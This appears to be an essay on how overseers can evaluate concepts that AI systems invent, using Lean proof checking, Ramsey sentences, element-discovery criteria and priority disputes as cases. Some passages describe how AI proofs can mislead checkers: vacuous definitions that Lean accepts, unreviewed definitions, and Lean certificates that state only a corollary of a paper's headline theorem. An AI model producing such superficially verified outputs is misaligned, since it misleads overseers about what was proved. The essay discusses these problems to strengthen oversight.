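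The proof, however, introduces a new code, which is a way of writing information with redundancy so that a test of a few symbols can detect errors. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that it invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She knew the long code and the short code, which researchers in the area usually tried, but this was neither. She found the paper containing the proof impossible to read without AI help, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the test was supposed to guarantee. Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text.

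Readers can rely on the theorem without understanding the new code. In Lean the code is a definition, so it can be eliminated, and it cannot add any theorem about labels and links that was not provable without it. If the AI system had defined the code badly, the proof would have failed the check or the system would have had to prove the theorem another way, but the checker would not have accepted a false conclusion about labels and links. The Lean certificate that came with the proof justifies belief in the conclusion whether or not the code turns out to be a natural object that mathematicians want to keep. Moshkovitz suspects that a proof might exist that uses a different and more natural code.

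The same holds for the larger results that followed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it all. Sometimes outsiders can even compare proofs they haven't read. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than a close relative, the determinant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives their lower bounds on the size of a circuit that computes the permanent of an n × n table. Anthropic's bound is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's is exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). A reader can see that Anthropic's result is stronger without learning a new concept,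 because 4/3 is larger than 5/4.

When a result has been verified but not yet understood, mathematicians cannot use its concept for anything else. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven specialists in formal proof, accept that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is correct but call its written proof mostly incomprehensible. They want mathematicians to be able to work with formal proofs afterwards, for example by generalising a result or adjusting a concept to suit their purposes better. When a company produced a formal proof about packing spheres in February 2026, the original project team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more work than starting again.

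OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, none of which had been through the proof checker Lean. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. A wrong sign is one of the most familiar mistakes in mathematics, and experts could recognise this one once someone pointed it out. But Avigad and colleagues describe most of the written proofs in the release as impenetrable, so overseers can't count on finding such errors by reading.

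### New concepts in the statement of a theorem

A checker offers much less protection when the new concept appears in the conclusion, because someone then has to judge the definition. Xena illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice the mistake in seconds because mathematicians know what the theorem is supposed to say.

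Longer definitions are harder to check. Lean has a shared library called Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have reviewed, but many advanced concepts are not in it yet. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The essay's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully, and regards the proof's existence as by far the best evidence that they are right.

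That is good evidence for this theorem, because mathematicians already believed the classification and a mistaken definition would probably have made it false. It would be much weaker evidence for a concept that an AI system had just invented, since nobody would know in advance what ought to be true of it. Suppose a system defines a "robust" number as an even prime greater than two, and then proves that every robust number is a perfect square. Lean would accept the proof, because no robust numbers exist to contradict the theorem. In a real case, thousands of lines of code would hide the fact that nothing meets the definition. An overseer can guard against this by asking for a formally checked example of the concept, a checked example of something outside it, and a proof that the concept has some property that any reasonable version of it should have.

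Lean users have developed habits that help. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one contributor recommends putting the statement in a separate "challenge file" that uses nothing outside Mathlib, so that readers have a clear target and a change to the theorem can't go unnoticed. Lean's public leaderboard follows the same principle and is meant for problems that can be stated mostly with existing definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, teaches students to list every axiom on which a proof depends, because an axiom, unlike a definition, can make new theorems provable in the old vocabulary. A system stuck on a hard step could assume it as an axiom, and the result would be only a conditional theorem.

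Overseers also have to check that the certificate and the paper are about the same claim. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A more recent example concerns exotic spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere in overall shape but differ in the finer structure needed for calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists, while OpenAI also claims in its six papers that there are infinitely many.

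Machine checking also has practical limits. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could not confirm that the code compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. But these are problems with a program, which people can inspect and repair without understanding the new mathematics.

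### "There is something that…"

No program can check a claim about alloys in this way, because the claim's truth depends on the alloys. The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap once hoped to connect theory and evidence by translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that he believed every scientific statement could be translated into one basic vocabulary. But most theoretical terms can't be translated this way. In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found another method, which rewrites the theory as a whole instead of translating its individual words.

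The method is to replace the new term with "something". The two laws about K-alloys become the single sentence "There is some property such that every banded alloy has it and everything that has it resists fatigue." In symbols, a theory T(K) becomes ∃X T(X), which philosophers call its Ramsey sentence. The Ramsey sentence contains only the old vocabulary and logic.

The Ramsey sentence also has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the theory. If K satisfies the laws, then something does, so the theory implies its Ramsey sentence and everything that follows from it. Conversely, suppose the theory implies some claim that does not mention K. The same proof works for any property that satisfies the laws, so the claim also follows from the Ramsey sentence alone.

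This seems to answer the premise about expression completely, since overseers can state the theory in their own terms and test it, whatever the new concept is. But they lose the concept's identity. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* (2022) calls what remains a "ghost" or shadow of a concept, and notes that the theory implies its Ramsey sentence but the Ramsey sentence does not imply the theory. Carnap filled this gap by adding the sentence "If anything satisfies the laws, K does." No experiment could test that sentence, so he treated it as part of what "K" means.

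The mathematician Max Newman had already found the weakness in 1928, in an argument against Bertrand Russell. Russell thought we can know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations in it but not what those relations are. Newman replied that this view is "either trivial or false", as Votsis puts it in *Is Structure Not Enough*. If there are enough things, someone can always find relations among them that form a given pattern.

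An example with six alloys, A to F, shows how this affects the Ramsey sentence. Suppose only A, B and C are banded, and only A, B, C and D resist fatigue. The Ramsey sentence requires a property that applies to A, B and C and to nothing that lacks resistance. "Being A, B or C" meets this requirement, and so does "being A, B, C or D". Such a property exists whenever the prediction about banded alloys is true, so the Ramsey sentence would be true even if A, B and C resisted fatigue for three unrelated reasons, which would make "banded" no better a category than jade.

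William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the argument in 1985. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a post on the mathematical philosophy blog M-Phi, gives a version in which the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that fits the observations and contains the right number of unobservable things. If the theory of K-alloys referred to invisible defects in the metal, for example, an overseer could learn from its Ramsey sentence how many things must exist to play the part of defects, but nothing else about them. A companion post, *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), corrects one detail. The theory must fit all the observable facts at once, and the truth of each prediction in the old vocabulary does not guarantee this.

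Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that Newman's objection ignores the central role of observation. He has a point, since the Ramsey sentence of a good theory makes risky predictions and can fail. But Newman was questioning what the sentence adds to those predictions, and Zahar's reply seems weaker there. A more promising repair is to require the property to be natural in David Lewis's sense, which would exclude "being A, B or C". But van Fraassen's objection to Lewis applies here too, since overseers would have no test for which properties are natural. Other attempts to strengthen the Ramsey sentence also face difficulties. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) argues that treating the Ramsey sentence, or something like it, as a theory's structural content leads to implausible conclusions about when two theories are the same.

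### How far a successful prediction reaches

These results allow a fairly exact account of what an overseer learns when a new concept makes a successful prediction. Write O for the old-vocabulary claim that banded alloys resist fatigue, R for the Ramsey sentence and T for the full theory of K. T implies R, and R implies O. A claim can never be more probable than something it implies, so

P(T) ≤ P(R) ≤ P(O).

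However good the evidence is, the overseer should not be more confident that K exists than that banded alloys resist fatigue. An engineer who wants to build a bridge may need only O. By Newman's argument, R adds little to O, so almost everything distinctive about K comes from the step from R to T, where the old vocabulary helps least.

One famous success in optics involved a concept that physicists later abandoned. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as waves in the ether. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who opposed the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which he considered absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Everyone involved could describe the result in ordinary words. It strongly supported Fresnel's equations, many of which physicists still use, but gave much less support to the ether. Electromagnetic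 fields satisfy those equations, so something like the theory's Ramsey sentence survived without the ether.

A success also covers only the conditions tested. If metallurgists have broken four hundred banded alloys at room temperature, they have good grounds for trusting the next one at room temperature, provided that the class is not gerrymandered like "grue". They have much weaker grounds for trusting it in a jet engine. Engineers often know which changes of condition are likely to matter for a familiar kind, but for K they would have to find out by experiment, because they don't know what makes an alloy K.

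Chance successes become a problem when an AI system proposes concepts in bulk. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a test and retrains on them. Let M be the share of candidates that are both sound and new, and U the share that are unsound. The test passes a fraction r of the sound candidates and a fraction δ of the unsound ones. When repeats within a batch are rare, a batch of N candidates yields about NrM sound discoveries and NδU mistakes, so mistakes outnumber discoveries when δU exceeds rM.

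If half of the 10,000 candidates in a batch are unsound and a tenth are both sound and new, a test that passes 90% of sound candidates and 2% of unsound ones will let through about 900 discoveries and 100 mistakes. Later, when the system has used up the easy discoveries and only 0.5% of its candidates are sound and new, the same test will let through about 45 discoveries but still 100 mistakes. This is much less of a problem for formal proofs, because a proof checker's false-positive rate is close to zero. A laboratory test of a new kind of alloy isn't guaranteed to have such a low rate. Unless the share of unsound candidates also shrinks, overseers will have to make the test stricter as discoveries become rarer.

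## The criteria scientists use to accept a new kind

Physicists who make new chemical elements often have only a few atoms as evidence, so they too risk mistaking a chance success for a discovery. In 1991, the international unions of chemists (IUPAC) and physicists (IUPAP) published unusually detailed criteria for accepting a new element, which they revised in 2020. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2020) report in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* that other experiments have reproduced the discoveries that the unions' panels accepted.

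### Two laboratories and three elements

An element's atomic number, Z, is the number of protons in its nucleus. To make a very heavy element, physicists fire light nuclei at a heavy target and hope that a light nucleus fuses with a heavy one. The protons add up, so neon (10 protons) and plutonium (94) can make element 104. Most fused nuclei split almost at once, and scientists can mistake the fragments of a split nucleus for a new element, as Enrico Fermi did in 1934.

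From the 1960s a Soviet laboratory at Dubna and an American one at Berkeley made rival claims to elements 104 and 105, and later to 106. Dubna's best evidence for element 104 was chemical, as *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111* (Greenwood, 1997) explains. Element 104 belongs below titanium and zirconium in the periodic table, so its chloride should vaporise more easily than those of the elements just before it. The Dubna team fired neon at plutonium, chlorinated the new atoms within a fraction of a second and sent the vapour down a four-metre quartz tube. Some of the atoms that came through then split. Neon and plutonium have 104 protons between them, so these atoms could not have more, and no atom with fewer protons both splits in this way and forms a volatile chloride, so they had to be element 104. At about the same time, Berkeley fired carbon (6 protons)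 at californium (98 protons) and observed the products decay into known forms of element 102.

The two sides agreed on what element 104 would be but disagreed about which experiments had proved that its atomic number was new. *Criteria for the Discovery of Chemical Elements* (Lefort, Hoff and colleagues, 1976), co-written by Berkeley's Glenn Seaborg, gives as its basic criterion that a new element's atomic number must differ from all known ones.

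In 1974 the unions appointed a panel of three Americans, three Soviets and three scientists from other countries. They wanted the laboratories to repeat the experiments in front of each other's representatives. The panel never met, which Greenwood blames partly on its composition. The unions started again in 1986 with the Transfermium Working Group, named after fermium, element 100. Its nine members, including Greenwood, came from countries without a major laboratory in the field. After five years they divided the credit for elements 104 and 105 between Dubna and Berkeley, and credited element 106 to a team from Berkeley and Livermore.

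The laboratories did not all accept this analysis, and the names took until 1997 to settle.

| Element | Soviet name | American name | IUPAC's 1994 proposal | 1997 decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | kurchatovium | rutherfordium | dubnium | rutherfordium |
| 105 | nielsbohrium | hahnium | joliotium | dubnium |
| 106 | none | seaborgium | rutherfordium | seaborgium |

Between 1994 and 1997, IUPAC moved the name "dubnium" from element 104 to 105 and "rutherfordium" from 106 to 104, though not because of any new finding about the atoms. It also dropped a rule against naming elements after living people, which had kept Seaborg's name off element 106.

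### What counts as a new element

Under the 1991 definition, scientists have discovered an element when they have shown by experiment, "beyond reasonable doubt", the existence of a nuclide that has an atomic number "not identified before" and lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A nuclide is a type of nucleus defined by its numbers of protons and neutrons.

The working group chose 10⁻¹⁴ seconds as the minimum lifetime because a nucleus needs roughly that long to acquire its outer electrons. Those electrons give an atom its chemistry, and the group did not think a nucleus without them was self-evidently an element. Physicists at the French accelerator GANIL fired nickel (28) at uranium (92) and detected X-rays that they attributed to element 120. The fused nuclei then split, and the X-rays gave a lower limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds for their average lifetime, a four-thousandth of what the definition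 requires. Hofmann and colleagues use this as an example of an observation that does not count as a discovery.

Under the definition, a laboratory has to show only that the element's atomic number differs from every one already observed, so in principle it could prove that it had a new element without knowing which one. Hofmann and colleagues doubt that this would happen often, because the most convincing way to show that the number is new is to measure it. They would also wait until the number is known before naming the element.

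A laboratory can get the number of neutrons wrong and still be credited with discovering an element, provided the error did not matter to the argument. If the laboratory needed that number to work out the atomic number (Z), the panel has to ask whether it reached the right Z by luck, in which case the claim fails.

### Counting back from a known nucleus

By 2016 the periodic table was complete up to element 118, and IUPAC and IUPAP wanted new criteria before anyone claimed the next element. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2018) published a draft in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Provisional Report)*, and the unions invited comments until March 2019. Unlike the 1991 group, which had worked from completed experiments, Hofmann's group had to write criteria for experiments that nobody had done yet. It kept the old definition and concentrated on the evidence.

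The most important evidence for a new element is a decay chain. On 9 November 1994, a group at the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt, Germany, detected one atom of element 110. It emitted four alpha particles in succession, each carrying away two protons. The third emission left a nuclide of element 104 that Berkeley had identified around 1970, so the original atom had 104 + 3 × 2 = 110 protons. Hofmann and colleagues call such a recognised nuclide an "anchor". They accept a single chain as proof if the anchor is secure and the measurements are good.

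Unrelated events can imitate a chain. A silicon detector records where and when each nucleus lands, along with any later decays at the same spot. If background events hit that spot at an average rate r, the probability of at least one within a time t is

1 − e^(−rt).

Suppose a false decay occurs every 1,000 seconds on average. The chance of one within a given second is about 0.001, and the chance of three in succession, each within a second of the last, is about one in a billion. But if the physicists must wait up to 1,000 seconds for each decay, the chance of one false decay rises to 63%, and of three in succession to about 25%. Laboratories therefore have to publish their background rates, and Hofmann and colleagues also ask them to count how many accidental chains appear as they widen the limits on time, energy and position.

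Statistics can also expose errors in accepted data. A nuclide has one half-life, however it decays. But of 27 decays attributed to flerovium-286, an isotope of element 114, the 14 alpha decays imply a half-life of 109 milliseconds and the 13 fissions imply 231 milliseconds. Hofmann and colleagues infer that some of the slower fissions were probably not decays of flerovium-286.

A second line of evidence is the cross-reaction, in which physicists make the same nucleus in two ways. For example, they can make seaborgium, element 106, by firing neon at curium (10 + 96 protons) or magnesium at plutonium (12 + 94). If the same decays appear both times, they are less likely to come from a side reaction peculiar to one beam.

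X-rays are more direct, because each element emits them at characteristic energies that depend on its atomic number. In a decay chain, however, they identify only the nucleus that emits them and the one that decayed into it. A nucleus further up may have captured an electron, turning a proton into a neutron without leaving a signal, so counting back through the chain would give an atomic number that is off by one. A handful of atoms also yields very few X-rays. Physicists at GSI tried the method on chains from element 115 and showed that it could work, but they did not collect enough data for a definite conclusion.

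### Chains that end too soon

In the late 1990s, physicists at Dubna began firing calcium (element 20) at plutonium (element 94) to make element 114. They saw nuclei emit alpha particles one after another, but the last nucleus in each chain split before the chain reached a known nucleus. They knew that each nucleus had two fewer protons than the one before, but not how many protons any of them had. If the fused nucleus had emitted an alpha particle at the very start, the chain would have begun at element 112 instead of 114. Their difficulty resembled the one Newman raised about Ramsey sentences, because they knew how the nuclei were related but not which elements they were.

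Physicists tested whether the nuclei had lost an alpha particle by comparing two machines that filter the products of a collision. A nucleus that emits an alpha particle recoils, which changes its velocity. The filter at Darmstadt selected nuclei by velocity and would have rejected most of those that had recoiled, whereas the gas-filled filter at Dubna would have let many through. Both machines gave the same yield for two of the decay chains, which was strong evidence against a lost alpha particle. The recoil from a lost proton is too small for either machine to detect, so the physicists also had to compare yields at different beam energies and look for regular differences between nuclides with odd and even numbers of particles. They then used the two chains as reference points for most of the others, including those of elements 115, 117 and 118.

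The first chain, from late 1998, shows how uncertain such an assignment can be. The Dubna group tentatively identified it as one isotope of element 114, and later work suggested a different isotope. By 2016, a third possibility was that the chain contained element 113, which nobody was known to have made in 1998. Hofmann and colleagues still can't say which is right. They think the panels were correct to reject the chain as a discovery of either element, even though it may have been the first observation of one of them.

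### Judgement, and who exercises it

The unions had asked the 1991 group for criteria that "must be satisfied", but the group concluded that no such list was possible. *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical* (Wapstra, 1991) explains why. A clear X-ray spectrum is almost the only property that establishes a new element by itself. Other properties have to be combined, the combination needed varies from case to case, and a fixed code would put research in a "strait jacket".

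Hofmann and colleagues also warn against using their criteria as a checklist. In their account of element 116, the cross-reaction evidence from making a chain with a heavier target would have contributed nothing unless physicists had already recognised a form of element 112 further down the chain. A panel that ticked one box for the cross-reaction and another for the recognised form would have counted the same evidence twice. Measurements also differ in quality, and nobody can foresee every method that a laboratory will use.

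The same goes for replication. The 1991 group wanted to require it, preferably in another laboratory and with another technique, but decided that this was unreasonable when a single atom might take months to produce. It would waive replication only where the data left no reasonable doubt. Hofmann and colleagues are more willing to waive it for familiar methods, because each success with a method partly confirms the others, but they require it for unfamiliar ones. An overseer could reasonably adopt this rule, because an AI system's method of finding a new concept will often have no track record.

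The choice of experts matters a great deal when they weigh the evidence. Under the current rules, a panel has six members from six countries. None may come from an institution that is making the claim, disputing it or defending an earlier claim now in question. Greenwood writes that the laboratories have whole careers, national pride and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Someone with that much at stake might, in good faith, give too much weight to a convenient result.

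Barring claimants from judging also excludes some of the people who know most about the experiments. The unions deal with this by having one group write the criteria and another judge the claims. The group that revised the criteria included scientists from Darmstadt, Dubna and Berkeley, which was acceptable because it was not judging any claims. A judging panel can question the claimants and examine their raw data. Referees then review the panel's draft, and anyone may comment for five months after provisional publication.

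### The vote on Pluto

Astronomers faced a seemingly similar problem in 2005, when they announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that appeared slightly larger than Pluto. Either Eris was the tenth planet or Pluto's status was in doubt. The International Astronomical Union met in Prague in August 2006 to decide. An early draft definition of a planet would have given the solar system twelve, but about a week later a few hundred members voted for a different definition, which left eight. Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

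The number of planets went from nine to eight because astronomers voted, not because of anything they had seen that week. A vote could not have settled whether GSI had made element 110, because a panel that accepted the claim would have been wrong if the atom had contained 108 protons. An observation could show that Pluto had cleared its orbit after all, but no observation could show in the same way that Pluto "really" is a planet.

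We can therefore roughly distinguish discovering a kind from drawing a boundary by asking what evidence would show that the decision was mistaken. When people can say only that a different choice would have been more useful, they are arguing about a boundary. Many planetary scientists say this about the 2006 definition of a planet, because they study mountains, ice and atmospheres, and for their purposes a round body is much the same sort of thing wherever it orbits.

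Boundaries need not be arbitrary, though. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that Earth has more than a million times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the combined mass of the other bodies in its zone. This gap existed before astronomers voted on the definition of "planet," but they chose to base the definition on it rather than on another gap.

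The definition of an element also involves a choice, because a nucleus must last at least about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds to count. Nothing in physics singles out that threshold, and a stricter panel might have required an atom that lasts long enough for a chemist to study. In *The Search for Superheavy Elements*, Kragh (2017) doubts that elements beyond 110 exist in the same sense as oxygen, and argues that international commissions, not nature, decide whether they exist. He is right that commissions set the threshold and grant official recognition, but they don't determine how many protons a nucleus has.

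Kragh's doubt is partly justified if a kind is supposed to support inferences about its members. Chemists can infer a lot about an ordinary element from its place in the periodic table. The inference is less reliable for the heaviest elements, of which laboratories make at most a few atoms a day. In October 2026, Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz announced the first measurement of how stable a compound of such an element is, in *Chemical bond of a superheavy element compound probed at GSI/FAIR*. The bond between seaborgium and carbon monoxide was weaker than seaborgium's position in the table suggests. The difference is due to relativity, because electrons near such a highly charged nucleus move at close to the speed of light. Seaborgium is still element 106, but chemists can infer less about its chemistry from its atomic number alone than they might expect.

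An AI system that proposes a new concept is likely to offer both a kind and a boundary for it. For example, it might report that certain alloys share a cause of fatigue resistance, and that an alloy belongs to the kind if its banding exceeds some degree. Overseers should test the claim about the cause, but they can set the cut-off themselves to suit their purpose.

### What the physicists knew in advance

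The element panels had an advantage that overseers may lack, because physicists agree on what a new element would be before anyone makes it. Element 119, for example, would be an atom whose nucleus has 119 protons. The periodic table let chemists predict new elements even before anyone knew about protons. Wapstra recalls that in 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev, who knew of about 65 elements, predicted scandium, gallium and germanium from the gaps between them.

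Modern theory predicts much more. Hofmann and colleagues list eight forms of element 119 that laboratories might produce, with the decay chain to expect from each. Most should join a known chain after one to three unfamiliar decays, although two would pass through no known nuclide. *Beyond oganesson* (Hunt, 2026) reports that laboratories were still trying to make the element in May 2026. If one succeeds, the panel reviewing its claim will already have these predictions to check it against.

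An AI system could give its overseers the same advantage by reporting a new member of a classification they already accept. K-alloys are harder to evaluate because no theory that metallurgists share specifies what a K-alloy would be, how many other such classes to expect, or what a near miss would look like. The overseers could ask the system to state all this before they run any tests, which would at least stop it from adjusting the concept afterwards. But they would then be testing the concept against the system's own theory, which they would also have to judge.

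Scientists can also agree on a theory that is wrong. Antoine Lavoisier counted any substance that chemists could not break down as an element, so his list included a few compounds that were hard to break down. In 1910 chemists agreed that each element had its own atomic weight. An impartial panel using that criterion could have checked every measurement of the forty-odd substances that Soddy later fitted into ten places in the periodic table, and still accepted about thirty too many elements.

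## Priority disputes and what counts as discovering a kind

The laboratories at Dubna and Berkeley both claimed to have discovered element 104, but they agreed on what element 104 would be. The dispute over who discovered oxygen is harder to settle because the three chemists with a claim to it produced the same gas but had different ideas of what it was.

### Three chemists and one gas

In the 1770s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies give off. On this theory, the surrounding air absorbs the phlogiston, and a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more.

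Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to make oxygen, probably in 1771 or 1772, by heating substances such as saltpetre and the red oxide of mercury. A candle burned brightly in it. He called it "fire air" and thought that ordinary air is a mixture of fire air and another gas in which nothing burns. He also thought fire air combines with phlogiston to make heat, which escapes through the walls of the vessel. His book came out only in 1777.

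Joseph Priestley, an English minister, produced the gas on 1 August 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury with sunlight focused through a large lens. At first he took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. The following March he shut a mouse in a jar of it. He expected a mouse to last about a quarter of an hour in the same amount of common air, but this one lasted half an hour and then recovered. Priestley concluded that the gas was common air with much of its phlogiston removed, so it could absorb more than usual, and he called it dephlogisticated air.

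Antoine Lavoisier knew by 1772 that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning bodies lose something. In the autumn of 1774, Scheele sent him a letter with a recipe for making the new gas, and Priestley described it to him over dinner in Paris. Lavoisier repeated the mercury experiment and told the French Academy of Sciences in April 1775 that the gas was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded instead that it was a distinct gas that made up part of the atmosphere and combined with burning bodies. He named it oxygen, from the Greek for "acid-former", because he wrongly believed that all acids contain it. He also wrongly believed that the gas was a compound of oxygen and caloric, a weightless fluid of heat.

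### Kuhn's case against a single date

Kuhn used this history in *The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery* (*Science*, 1962) to argue that nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered, or by whom. If having the gas in a bottle is enough, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered oxygen, since Priestley's samples were impure too. If the discoverer has to recognise a distinct gas, then neither Priestley's work in 1774 and 1775 nor Lavoisier's in April 1775 qualifies. If the discoverer has to be right about what the gas is, even Lavoisier's work in 1777 doesn't qualify. Chemists gave up his theory of acids only after 1810 and caloric decades later, long after oxygen had become an ordinary chemical substance.

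Kuhn concluded that discovering a new sort of thing means recognising "both that something is and what it is", and that this takes time. He set aside Scheele, who published late, and was willing to say that chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and about 1777, but he thought any narrower date would be arbitrary. He made an exception for discoveries that a theory describes in advance, such as the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table. Overseers faced with an AI system's new concept are more likely to be in the position of chemists in 1775, who had no theory that described oxygen in advance.

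One could object that Priestley had discovered oxygen by March 1775 and that Lavoisier later discovered what it does, which gives two discoveries with fairly good dates. In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), Philip Kitcher argues that "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen in passages such as the one where Priestley writes that his chest felt light and easy after he breathed the gas. In other passages, where Priestley meant whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, Kitcher argues that the term refers to nothing. Priestley could also make the gas on demand, tell it from others and explain to strangers how to produce it.

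Kuhn has a good reply about Priestley. Priestley's theory held that airs differ in how much phlogiston they contain, so his gas was an extreme on a scale and not a separate kind. He had samples of oxygen but no category that matched it. The reply works less well for Scheele, who did identify a separate component of the air that supports burning. He was wrong only about what happens to it in a fire. His case suggests that an overseer can accept a new category while rejecting the theory that comes with it, as long as the category has evidence of its own.

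### What the quarrels are good for

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists, including modest ones, fight so bitterly over who was first, and why colleagues with nothing to gain join in. He argued that scientists' main reward for originality is recognition. A scientist who publishes a finding gives it away and keeps only the credit. Scientists therefore have reason to hide their work and to rush it, but also to put on record exactly what they have found.

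Early astronomers used anagrams to commit to a claim without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo circulated a scrambled Latin sentence and later revealed its meaning, that the highest planet, Saturn, was triple. He had seen something on either side of the planet and taken it for two companions. Christiaan Huygens published his own anagram in 1656 and revealed three years later that it described a thin, flat ring that surrounds Saturn without touching it. Because both men had committed themselves to a specific sentence, nobody could later credit Galileo with discovering the ring.

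Priority disputes can also show whether two findings were independent. In 1961 Merton reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which had two discoverers and 51 of which had three. He thought such cases were the normal pattern in science. If two groups draw the same new boundary, that is some evidence that the boundary is in the world and not in one group's habits, but only if they worked separately. Lavoisier wrote in 1789 that he, Priestley and Scheele had discovered the gas at about the same time, and Priestley answered that he had told Lavoisier about it at dinner. The three men therefore account for only two independent discoveries of the gas, though Lavoisier did not rely on the other two for his finding about the gain in weight.

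### The enzyme system of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory, an enzyme system. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its Claude agents found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

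One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic called it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the system behind the gene-editing tool, in which a similar array stores the sequences that guide an enzyme to its target.

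Nobody knew what ART did. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, shows that the array appears as separate units of RNA when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This supports the category, because the agents had not used that property to pick out the system. But the team had not shown that the enzyme was active.

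Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had published nothing about them but said "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude and using Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that the company had trained later models on what the team shared.

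Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. In October Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding." Recul reports that drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were in his private Claude account. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not prove it. He thought it more plausible that earlier knowledge and human direction had contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

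Anthropic posted the work as a preprint on 11 October. When it edited its announcement on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. The Copenhagen results were still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not compare them with Anthropic's.

As Merton would have expected, details that came out around the dispute make the claim narrower than the headline. The reverse transcriptase was already known, and Anthropic claims only that Claude seems to have been the first to notice the array and the partner gene. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, doubted even that much novelty, telling The New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems." Accounts of who did the work also differ. The announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory experiments. But Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes a search that ran without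 human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

### Where a concept came from

Yoon and colleagues offer unusual evidence of where their discovery came from. In transcripts of the search, Claude reads the DNA directly and remarks on the odd repeats, and the team traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Few human discoverers could document the moment of discovery as well. The transcripts make it unlikely that an agent simply recited a known result, but they can't show why the model treated such a pattern as worth reporting, because that depends on its training.

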